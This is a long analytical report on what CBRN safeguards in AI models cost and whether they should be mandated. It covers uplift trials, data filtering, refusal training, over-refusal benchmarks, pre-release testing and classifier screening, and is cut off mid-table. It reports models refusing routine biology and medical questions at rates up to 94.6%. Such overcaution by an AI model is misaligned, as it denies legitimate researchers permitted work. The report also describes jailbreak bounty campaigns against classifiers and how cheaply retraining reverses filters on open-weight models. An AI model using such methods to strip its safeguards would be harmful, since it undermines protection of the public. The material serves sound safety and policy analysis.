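# The cost of CBRN safeguards in AI models, and whether rival labs can be made to bear it

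## CBRN safeguards and the argument for making them compulsory

CBRN safeguards are measures that artificial intelligence (AI) developers use to try to keep their models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. These are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which have learned from enough scientific text to explain, plan and troubleshoot laboratory work. Companies have so far adopted most of these safeguards by choice. Each safeguard uses computing power, takes time, makes the model less useful or requires the company to disclose information it would otherwise keep secret. Some people in the industry therefore doubt that all competing companies will keep the safeguards voluntarily, and expect that governments will have to make them compulsory.

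The value of the safeguards depends on uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with using other sources, such as a search engine. A model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Definitions of uplift vary. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, counts working faster and needing less expertise. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, includes the lowering of "technical, operational, or motivational barriers" to acquiring a bioweapon. It treats two other dangers separately: help in evading controls on materials, and the design of agents unknown in nature. Experiments mostly measure only success at a task relative to a comparison group.

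Biology dominates the discussion because a contagious disease keeps spreading after the attacker stops. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people when it released sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway in 1995. COVID-19 killed about 7 million by the confirmed count that RAND uses, and the influenza of 1918 killed an estimated 50 to 100 million. Nuclear weapons can also kill vast numbers of people, but they require rare materials and protected information. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, names biology as the area that worries him most, partly because defenders must organise detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations while the disease spreads on its own. The main published measurements of uplift concern biology, so the case for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons rests largely on analogy.

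### From training data to public use

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text across a huge collection of documents. A developer can filter hazardous papers out of that collection beforehand, so that the model never learns from them. But much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves both medicine and weapons, so a filter meant to remove weapons knowledge may also remove some medical knowledge. Later training uses examples and feedback to turn the pretrained model into an assistant. At this stage, developers add refusal training, which teaches the model to decline hazardous requests. According to Amodei, Anthropic's written principles for Claude include a few absolute prohibitions, one of which covers help with CBRN weapons.

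Before releasing a model, developers ask it expert questions, have people try to talk it out of its refusals, and sometimes compare novices who have the model with novices who do not. The results help them decide which protections the release needs.

During inference, when the model answers the public's requests, the developer can run a classifier, a separate and usually smaller system that reads requests and answers and blocks hazardous ones. Anthropic added one in mid-2025 because it reasoned that determined users can get any model past its refusal training. Classifiers also block harmless requests, a fault that engineers call over-refusal. Those on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at first blocked many ordinary biology questions. The Hindustan Times reported that an update in August 2026 cut the false blocks by about 85%. In September, the company began to open more of the model's biology capabilities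 to vetted professionals.

Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* explains that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts the measures along similar lines, into limits on capability, training of behaviour, detection of misuse and control of access. Several of these depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it without a classifier and retrain it, which may remove its refusals. Filtering the training data offers more protection in that case, since a user would have to supply knowledge that the model never had.

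### Two activities called monitoring

Labs that monitor their users check requests and answers for signs of misuse and close accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of activity that could have supported bioweapons development. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the users were working scientists, and that the company banned them while conceding that it could not "assert that they intended harm". One was preparing a grant application for work that would make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible, and Anthropic found signs that a military research body was behind it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*.

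Data-centre monitoring is aimed at the lab rather than its users. An outside party, such as a regulator or an inspector from another country, checks what the AI chips in a data centre are doing, perhaps by copying the traffic between servers or by re-running a sample of declared work on trusted machines. The purpose is verification, which means giving one party evidence that another is keeping an agreed rule. A lab may read its users' requests closely without allowing any outsider to inspect its chips. An inspector who knows only how many chips are busy, and for how long, cannot tell whether they are running a classifier.

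### What the experiments on uplift have found

Concern grew out of written tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong, which the non-profit SecureBio helped to build. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, published in April 2025. A year later the newest models scored 55% to 61%. However, novices working with a model's help had reached only 28%, as Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports. A model's own score is evidently not a measure of how much an untrained person can get out of it.

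The 28% comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), in which novices had up to 13 hours to work on problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they also beat experts working without AI on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted, which suggests that the safeguards of 2025 worked poorly. These results need careful interpretation because ten people without a scientific background did the written tasks, another 47 typically did one coding task each, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

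The result was much weaker for physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

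That comparison settles little, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, which ran the trial, concedes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that was not part of the original plan. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a slight reduction in success and more than a doubling, but makes a very large effect unlikely. People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The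 researchers warn against treating these results as a worst case, because models and users' skill with them have both improved since.

Models that outscore virologists may have helped so little at the bench because lab work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by practice. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found another cause. In the cloning task, the original analysis had credited 56 participants in the AI group with choosing the right materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used both the right materials and a workable method, and 12 of those succeeded. That puts the success rate at the hands-on step as high as 41%, though the 29 may have been abler to begin with. Bad advice from the models accounted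 for part of the failure, and the 2026 models that the team tried no longer made several of the same mistakes. A repeat of the trial today could well find more uplift, but nobody has published one yet.

Sceptics also argue that, even with better advice, an attacker must get through many steps in sequence. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* points out that seven steps with an even chance each give less than a 1% chance overall. Improvements at several steps also multiply, however. If a model raised two of the seven steps from 50% to 71%, which is about the trial's central estimate, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 1.6%. If it raised all seven, the overall chance would reach 9%. The trial does not show which case is closer to the truth, because it left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested the steps separately. *The Myth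 of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) replies that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some support for this, since more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, a task the researchers had expected most beginners to fail.

### The developers' thresholds and the question of motive

Developers use this kind of evidence to set thresholds, capability levels at which they promise stronger protection. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training. Amodei writes that Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested its models doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, and that the company therefore released Claude Opus 4 under its "AI Safety Level 3" protections.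 Only the doubling falls within the laboratory trial's interval, though the trial and Anthropic's tests measured different things.

By 2026 attention had shifted towards skilled users. Anthropic said that Opus 4 and its contemporaries could not give such users meaningful help with dangerous research, but that its newer models' greater abilities had led it to restrict a wider range of biology questions. In August it stated that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, lists a change to the company's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. When a developer sets the threshold, runs the test and can change the threshold, its findings are weak evidence of either danger or safety. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) quotes someone outside the companies, lead author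 of RAND's biosecurity strategy, as saying that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

Even if a model could guide an unskilled person through every step of a biological attack, few people might use it that way. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that people who want to commit mass murder seldom have the necessary expertise, and that those with the expertise usually have careers and a good deal to lose. Amodei fears that AI will break this pattern by giving a disturbed loner the ability of a virologist. The best objection to his view, he thinks, is that most such people lack the patience for months of work, and that a disease may infect the attacker, is hard to aim, and does not suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. He answers that motives change, that ideological groups such as the 9/11 hijackers do plan patiently, and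 that a single successful attack would be enough.

That answer adds up a small risk over millions of people and several years, without putting a figure on it. It makes a good case for cheap precautions but a less certain one for expensive ones, so the whole dispute depends partly on the price of the safeguards and the strength of other barriers. Amodei wrote that no federal rule required American suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders, but by November 2026 the United States had imposed new rules on such orders, according to a *Science* headline carried by Homeland Security Newswire.

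### The argument in five premises

Amodei also gives the case for compulsion in outline. Anthropic's classifiers take up close to 5% of the cost of inference in some models, and nothing obliges a rival to run any. He fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by dropping its safeguards although all would be worse off if everyone did. The damage from an attack would be an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the company that caused it. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

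1. Safeguards cost the lab that adopts them.
2. A lab that skips them gains on its rivals.
3. Voluntary adoption will therefore not last.
4. A rule that requires safeguards holds only if someone can check compliance.
5. Some government, or group of governments, can impose the rule and check it.

The second premise needs its own evidence. A saving of a few per cent may be too small to win customers, and a reputation for weak safeguards may lose some. Over-refusal could matter more than computing costs, because a biologist whose ordinary questions are refused has a reason to try another company's model. Amodei's company already pays for its classifiers and would benefit if its rivals had to pay too, which is a reason to look for independent figures.

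The record on the third premise is mixed so far. When the major labs received the virology test's results in 2025, OpenAI introduced new protections, xAI promised some for later models, and Anthropic published the scores without proposing specific measures. Yet the leading developers strengthened their safeguards that year though no law required it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since committed up to £200 million to a British biosecurity laboratory. But Anthropic's 2026 safety policy lists what the company will do alone separately from what it would like everyone to have to do, and the blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has not committed to meeting the second, longer list if others do not.

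The case for the fourth premise does not assume that labs act in bad faith. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biology classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). If a company that advocates these safeguards can leave them off for that long, a written promise from a less willing company gives little assurance without inspection.

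The fifth premise matters most politically. Amodei would start with laws that make companies disclose their tests and safeguards, then move to narrow requirements as the evidence gets stronger. He thinks the time for such requirements may be near for bioweapons. He doubts most proposals for international cooperation on AI but makes a partial exception for bioweapons, because "Even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks." However, a shared interest in preventing attacks does not by itself enable governments to inspect each other's data centres or control open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and an attacker needs only one capable model without safeguards.

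## What CBRN safeguards add to the cost of training

Building CBRN safeguards into a new model affects the developer in four ways. The work uses compute, the amount of calculation chips perform, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or chip-hours. It may delay the release. The model may lose capability, because it knows less, reasons less well or refuses harmless requests. The developer also needs specialist staff, such as virologists who can tell a dangerous protocol from an ordinary one.

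A test that occupies only a few dozen chips may still delay a model's release by weeks. Ten thousand chips can share a calculation and finish it within the hour, but buying more chips doesn't make cells in a laboratory experiment grow faster, and final tests can't start until the model is finished. The cost of a safeguard also depends on when the work happens. A company can prepare its training data months ahead, alongside other work, but the final tests come when the model could otherwise be earning money.

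### Filtering the training data

Several large developers have mentioned filtering hazardous material out of their pretraining data, but before 2025 none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filter worked. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives a full account of one such filter. Its team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data, and compared them.

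The filter starts from a list of 6,178 technical terms. To build the list, the team took 15,231 papers from a collection that experts had assembled as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and had a large language model extract technical terms that seldom appear in general text. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in biology papers were in the stand-in papers.

A program then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents passed this search and went straight into the training set. The search is cheap because it only matches strings of letters, which ordinary processors do quickly. In tests it flagged 98% of the stand-in documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were stand-ins, depending on the test set.

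Documents containing two or more of the terms went on to a classifier, a small language model that the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. These included papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because hazardous knowledge may also appear outside scientific papers. The classifier gave each document a score from 0 to 1, and the team discarded anything above 0.0105. This low threshold removes a good deal of harmless biology so that very little hazardous material gets through. In the strictest version, the team dropped the classifier and discarded every document that the word search had caught, about 8% of the total. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

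Applied to all the training data, the two-stage filter took compute equal to 0.83% of that used in training. Running the classifier only on the data for the last phase of training reduced this to 0.61%. About two thirds of the 0.83% went on a one-time step in which a large language model labelled and rewrote documents to train the classifier. Running the classifier over the documents took about 0.25%. The compute for that part grows with the number of documents, while training compute grows with the number of documents multiplied by the number of parameters, so for a model ten times the size trained on the same text, the share would fall to about 0.025%.

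Filtering took a larger share of chip time than of compute. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filter ran for about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that training a model took about five days on 128 of them. If all 80 chips were reserved for the filter throughout, it occupied 2,880 chip-hours, or 18% of the 15,632 used for training. The paper does not explain the difference between the two shares. A likely reason is that small models use large chips inefficiently, and the chips may also have stood idle during the word search.

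Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. Averaged over four standard tests, the unfiltered model scored 56.1%, the most strictly filtered one 55.5%, and one that used the classifier in the last phase 57.9%. On multiple-choice questions about the stand-in biology, filtering lowered accuracy from 43% to between 34% and 37%. When the model could not see the options side by side, accuracy fell from 36% to roughly 25%, the level expected from guessing. These were small models that the team stopped training early to save money, and the tests cover facts and common sense, so the results would not show whether a filtered model had become worse at helping to design a vaccine.

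Filtering's main advantage is that it is hard to reverse. Retraining can undo most other safeguards on an open-weight model within a few hundred steps, each of which adjusts the parameters once. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter removes. This is more than ten times what the best earlier methods withstood, although 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' original training text. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. When given a passage containing the answer, as a web search would provide, the filtered models used it well.

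O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, and expect that finding suitable text would be the harder part. The stand-in collection and its test questions, which cover more than biology, cost their makers over $200,000, more than two fifths of the $476,000 compute contract for all of the project's pretraining. The team could use this expert material without paying for it, but a developer that wanted a filter for real hazards would have to produce its own.

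### Filtering protein models

Developers also filter the training data for specialised biological models, most of which they release with open weights. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden units in sequences of amino acids, the units that make up proteins. Biologists use such models to judge, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the widely used ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

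Choosing what to remove is simpler here than with text, because the database records which organism each protein comes from. The narrowest filter removed proteins from virus families that infect humans, which made up 0.113% of all sequences. The broadest removed all viral proteins and closely related proteins from other organisms, which together made up 4.77%.

At 3 billion parameters, leaving all viral proteins out of the training data lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects by 0.124 for viral proteins, while results for other proteins stayed roughly the same. The loss grew with model size. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models improved by 0.196 on this measure for viral proteins, and the filtered ones by only 0.071. The loss also varied between viral families. Retroviruses accounted for about three quarters of the largest model's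 loss in predicting hidden amino acids, and were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that its predictions of mutation effects had become worse.

Further training on the removed proteins restored almost all the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. By the usual rule of thumb, that is less than half a percent of the compute used to train the model initially. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for a much larger model. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2. They suspect that the filter would have a larger effect with longer training.

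The same paper states that reversing a filter would cost less than $100. This figure is for the language-model filter in *Deep Ignorance* and is separate from the $47 to $79. O'Brien and colleagues' four retraining runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. From this, Maiwald and colleagues calculate that one full run would take nearly 10 chip-hours and cost about $50. Maiwald and colleagues say the 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost ability, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say the filtered models withstood them. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, reversing the filter would cost at least $50.

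Both sums leave out the cost of finding the data. This omission matters little for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public, but for text, finding the data may be the larger expense. A filter on a model that anyone can download is therefore a weaker barrier for proteins than for language, at least at these sizes.

### Refusal training and the safety tax

Refusal training, unlike filtering, changes how a model responds to requests rather than limiting what it learns. In the simplest method, the developer collects hazardous questions, writes a refusal for each, and continues training until the model produces similar refusals for questions outside that set. With reinforcement learning, the model instead generates several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

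This training can damage other abilities, an effect researchers call the safety tax. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured it in an open 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to reason before answering. Huang and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 examples, using either short stock refusals or refusals that follow a long chain of reasoning, then tested it on mathematics, science and many kinds of harmful questions, not only those about weapons.

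| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions | Time for refusal training on eight H200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% | none |
| After it learned to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% | none |
| With short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% | 10 minutes |
| With reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% | 15 minutes |

Ten minutes of training on short stock refusals made the model very safe, as measured by the share of harmful questions it answered, but left it worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. The compute cost almost nothing, but the loss of ability would have made the product impossible to sell. Training on the short refusals lowered accuracy by 31 points. Training on refusals that included reasoning lowered it by only 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions.

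Later work suggests that much of this damage comes from crude training data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the loss grows the more the safety examples differ from the model's own writing. When the examples were short refusals, rewriting them to resemble the model's output improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary training on the originals. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the remedies known by then still left a slight loss.

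Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to have eliminated it. They define the tax as the fall in a model's score on reasoning tasks after safety training, or zero if the score does not fall. Their method trains safety and reasoning together. At each step the training program calculates a gradient for each aim, meaning the direction in which to move the parameters to improve it. Call these *s* for safety and *r* for reasoning. If their inner product *s·r* is negative, a step along *s* would make reasoning worse. The program then replaces *s* with

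*s* − (*s·r* / |*r*|²) *r*

which takes away the part of the safety step that opposes reasoning and keeps the rest. The guarantee is only approximate, because it treats the effect of each step as a straight line, so small losses can build up over many large steps.

In practice the method came close to the claim, though some scores fell slightly. For three smaller models, average scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge were between 0.7 points lower and 1.5 points higher after safety training than before. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.63% to 85.29%.

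The drawback of safety training was clearer in refusals. After the training, one of the smaller models refused 47.67% of harmless prompts that look like harmful ones, up from 4.67%. When the team added harmless examples to the training, the rate fell to 22.33% and the model's average safety score fell from 99% to 96%. These prompts are difficult by design, so a user with ordinary questions would meet far fewer refusals.

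No AI company appears to publish the share of its post-training compute that it uses for refusal training. The academic runs are a poor guide because they vary so widely, from ten minutes on eight chips to the 500 steps on 1,024 Huawei Ascend chips that Sun and colleagues used for the largest model. A developer that trains safety and reasoning in the same steps, as Sun and colleagues did, may have no separate share to report.

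### Refusals in legitimate biology

General tests of over-refusal are a poor measure of what a working biologist would lose. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) took 61 routine tasks from published research, such as designing small proteins that bind to a snake toxin, a step towards an antivenom. It gave them to 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools, and refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. The paper does not count every refusal as a mistake, because many of the tasks are dual-use, but a model that refuses them is applying a stricter standard than the journals that published the work.

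Most of these refusals came from filters that the companies run alongside their models, and only some from refusal training. The filters' own costs arise at inference. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, refused 4% of the routine tasks itself, while the company's filter blocked 40%. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 141 protein-design questions to 19 models, a third of them about harmless human proteins and the rest about proteins from pathogens or toxins, and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Almost all of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which also suggests a common mechanism in the service rather than refusals that each model generates case by case.

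Even a 4% refusal rate can matter when a model runs a long procedure by itself. Weidener and colleagues observe that a refusal at any step of an automated pipeline ends the run. If each of ten steps had an independent 4% chance of refusal, about a third of runs would fail.

However, equally cautious models can lose different amounts of usefulness. Weidener and colleagues also measured how well each model separated risky questions from harmless ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 did best, though it ranked only seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse on this measure than earlier versions of Opus, and caught no more of the dual-use questions.

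Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) argue in *BioTIER* that developers could restrict a small set of dangerous topics and leave most of biology open. To test whether models do this, they wrote 398 prompts that models should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that models should always answer. Of the 398, 149 concern dual-use research that the researchers would let verified scientists ask about.

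At least one model has refused a much wider range of requests. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused to diagnose textbook cases of inherited metabolic disease and to answer medical students' anatomy exam questions. The study appeared in July, before Anthropic updated the model's classifiers in August, and could not establish whether the company's classifier or the model itself caused the refusals. A developer that wants to reduce over-refusal needs to know the cause, because it can adjust a classifier in days but may have to repeat part of the training to change the model.

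### How long the tests take before release

Nobody seems to have published the total time a developer spends on CBRN tests before it releases a model. System cards, in which companies describe how they tested a new model, mainly give the conclusions. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training towards known biological weapons, but did not cross its threshold for helping experts towards novel ones. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro reached an alert level below the company's critical one. An estimate of the time has to start from the kinds of test behind these conclusions.

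Sets of written questions are the quickest tests to run. A company could collect a model's answers to all 542 BioTIER prompts within hours. If an expert then spent ten minutes on each answer to the 398 prompts that the model ought to refuse, the reading would take about 66 hours, or two working days for a team of four. Writing the prompts was much slower and involved 15 specialists with doctorates and three rounds of review at SecureBio. A developer can reuse the prompts on its next model.

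In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get hazardous help from the model despite its safeguards. The testing has no natural end, because specialists who find no weakness one week may find one the next, and each fix needs another round of testing. One to four weeks is a reasonable guess for a major release.

Trials with human participants take longest. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial ran for eight weeks, not counting recruitment or analysis. Marshall and colleagues call such studies expensive, slow and ethically constrained, and doubt that they can replace tests of the model alone. Developers can save time by relying on their assessment of an earlier model. Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6 with respect to CBRN, and reaching that conclusion takes less new evidence than a first assessment.

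A minor update might therefore need a few days of CBRN testing, and a major release might need two to four weeks. A release that waited for a laboratory trial might need well over two months.

### A worked example

The table is based on a hypothetical developer that trains a model on 10,000 H100 chips for 90 days, filters its data as O'Brien and colleagues did, and tests the finished model for two weeks. Every input is an assumption except the filter's share of compute.

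| Item | Assumption | Chip-hours | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,000 chips for 90 days | 21,600,000 | 90 |
| Filtering | 0.83% of training compute, on the same chips, equally efficient, finished before training starts | 179,000 | 0.75 |
| Testing | 100 chips for 14 days, starting when training ends, with no release in the meantime | 33,600 | 14 |
| Added by safeguards | Refusal training left out, for want of a published share | 213,000 (1%) | 14.75 (16%) |

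The safeguards add about 1% to the compute and 16% to the time. At $4 per chip-hour, the extra compute would cost about $850,000, compared with $86 million for the training run.

The figure for filtering could be too low or too high. If the filter took up 18% of chip-hours, as it may have in the original experiment, it would need almost 17 days on the full cluster. But the model here would be far larger than O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model, which reduces the filter's share. The developer could also prepare the data while the chips were in use for an earlier model.

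The two weeks of testing are harder to absorb. The developer could start on unfinished versions of the model and repeat only the most important tests at the end. This might save several days, though a serious problem found late would add more days than that. The other 9,900 chips can start on the next model during testing. The cost of the delay depends on how much the finished model would have earned in those two weeks and whether a rival released a better one in the meantime.

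## What it costs to screen requests and answers

A developer pays for data filtering and refusal training once per model, but it pays for screening every time someone uses the model. Developers accept this recurring cost because refusal training often fails against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried thousands of artificially generated jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which blocked only 14% of them without screening. The team had discarded any attacks that failed even on a model without refusal training, so the remaining ones were strong and the result is weak evidence about casual misuse. The team also tried training on attacks that had succeeded, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code.

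Anthropic designs its screening mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. A novice trying to make a weapon would need detailed, correct answers at many steps and could not tell when an answer was wrong, so a jailbreak that works only once would be of little use. Amodei makes a similar point about people who extract a single fact from Claude and conclude that they have beaten its classifiers. He is worried about step-by-step advice that continues for weeks or months.

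### How a classifier works beside the model

To build a classifier, Anthropic first writes what it calls a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. The allowed list includes explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines, and the blocked list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes questions and answers of both kinds. Software translates these examples, rewords them, or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and the company trains another language model on them to tell allowed content from blocked content. If a new threat appears, the company can change the list and generate new examples without collecting them by hand.

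The 2025 design used two classifiers. One read the user's request, and the other read the answer as the main model produced it, estimating after each token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a set threshold, the service cut the answer off. Users did not have to wait for a check of the finished text, but the company could not take back anything already on their screens.

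A classifier processes much the same text as the model it guards, so its cost depends mainly on its size relative to that model. At the extreme, a company that checked everything with a model as capable as the one it was guarding might double its costs, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

### Anthropic's 2025 system

Sharma and colleagues began near that extreme, with a prototype in which classifiers built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on ten CBRN questions. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No submission got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. But the prototype refused about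 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which made it useless as a product.

The cost figures come from a later version, which used classifiers built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of the artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The team applied estimated costs per token to a sample of real requests and calculated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of inference. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adds that this increase was not statistically significant.

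The 0.38-point figure probably understates how much full CBRN screening would have raised refusals at the time. Sharma and colleagues report that a version covering all CBRN subjects wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic, and that even the chemical-weapons version affected chemistry questions more than others.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak the chemical-weapons screening system for a week. The 339 people who got past at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four people got past all eight, one of them using what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

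### The exchange classifier and the cascade

Further testing exposed a weakness in checking requests and answers separately, since each can look harmless when its meaning depends on the other. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request that led to it. Attackers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt. But a Haiku-sized model had to replace the smaller one that had read the answers, and screening cost 50% more.

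To reduce the cost, the team arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. The first, about a third the size of the second, reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges, roughly a tenth of the total, to the second. A flag at the first stage leads only to a closer check, so the first stage can be oversensitive without causing many refusals. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

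1/3 + (0.1 × 1) = 0.43 units.

The cascade, a newer second-stage model and more efficient software together made screening 5.4 times cheaper than it was with the single exchange classifier. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost (0.33 of the 0.43 units), so any further large saving had to come from that stage.

### Reusing the model's own calculations

In the final design, a probe takes over the first stage. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the system normally discards after use. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

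*p* = σ(*w·a* + *b*)

Here *a* stands for the activations, training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe needs little extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

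Each example used to train the probe has a single label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may open innocently, so a simple probe learns to flag innocent openings. The team averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger a flag, and gave each position in the text a weight proportional to *e*^*z*, where *z* is the averaged score before its conversion to a probability. Training then concentrates on the passages the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. Without these two changes, more attacks got through.

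In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this approach on bioweapons prompts in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Their probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that costs 2% as much to run as the main model. Retraining only the main model's last layer as a classifier worked about as well as a separate classifier that costs 25% as much. They put the probe's own cost at 0.1% of the main model's and the retrained layer's at 4.25%, but only as illustrations, because the true figures depend on confidential details of the model. No one had yet attacked these probes directly.

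The finished 2026 system passes about 5.5% of traffic from the probe to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

### How large the saving is

The relative costs of all four designs appear in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues:

| Design | Cost of screening (last generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
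|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
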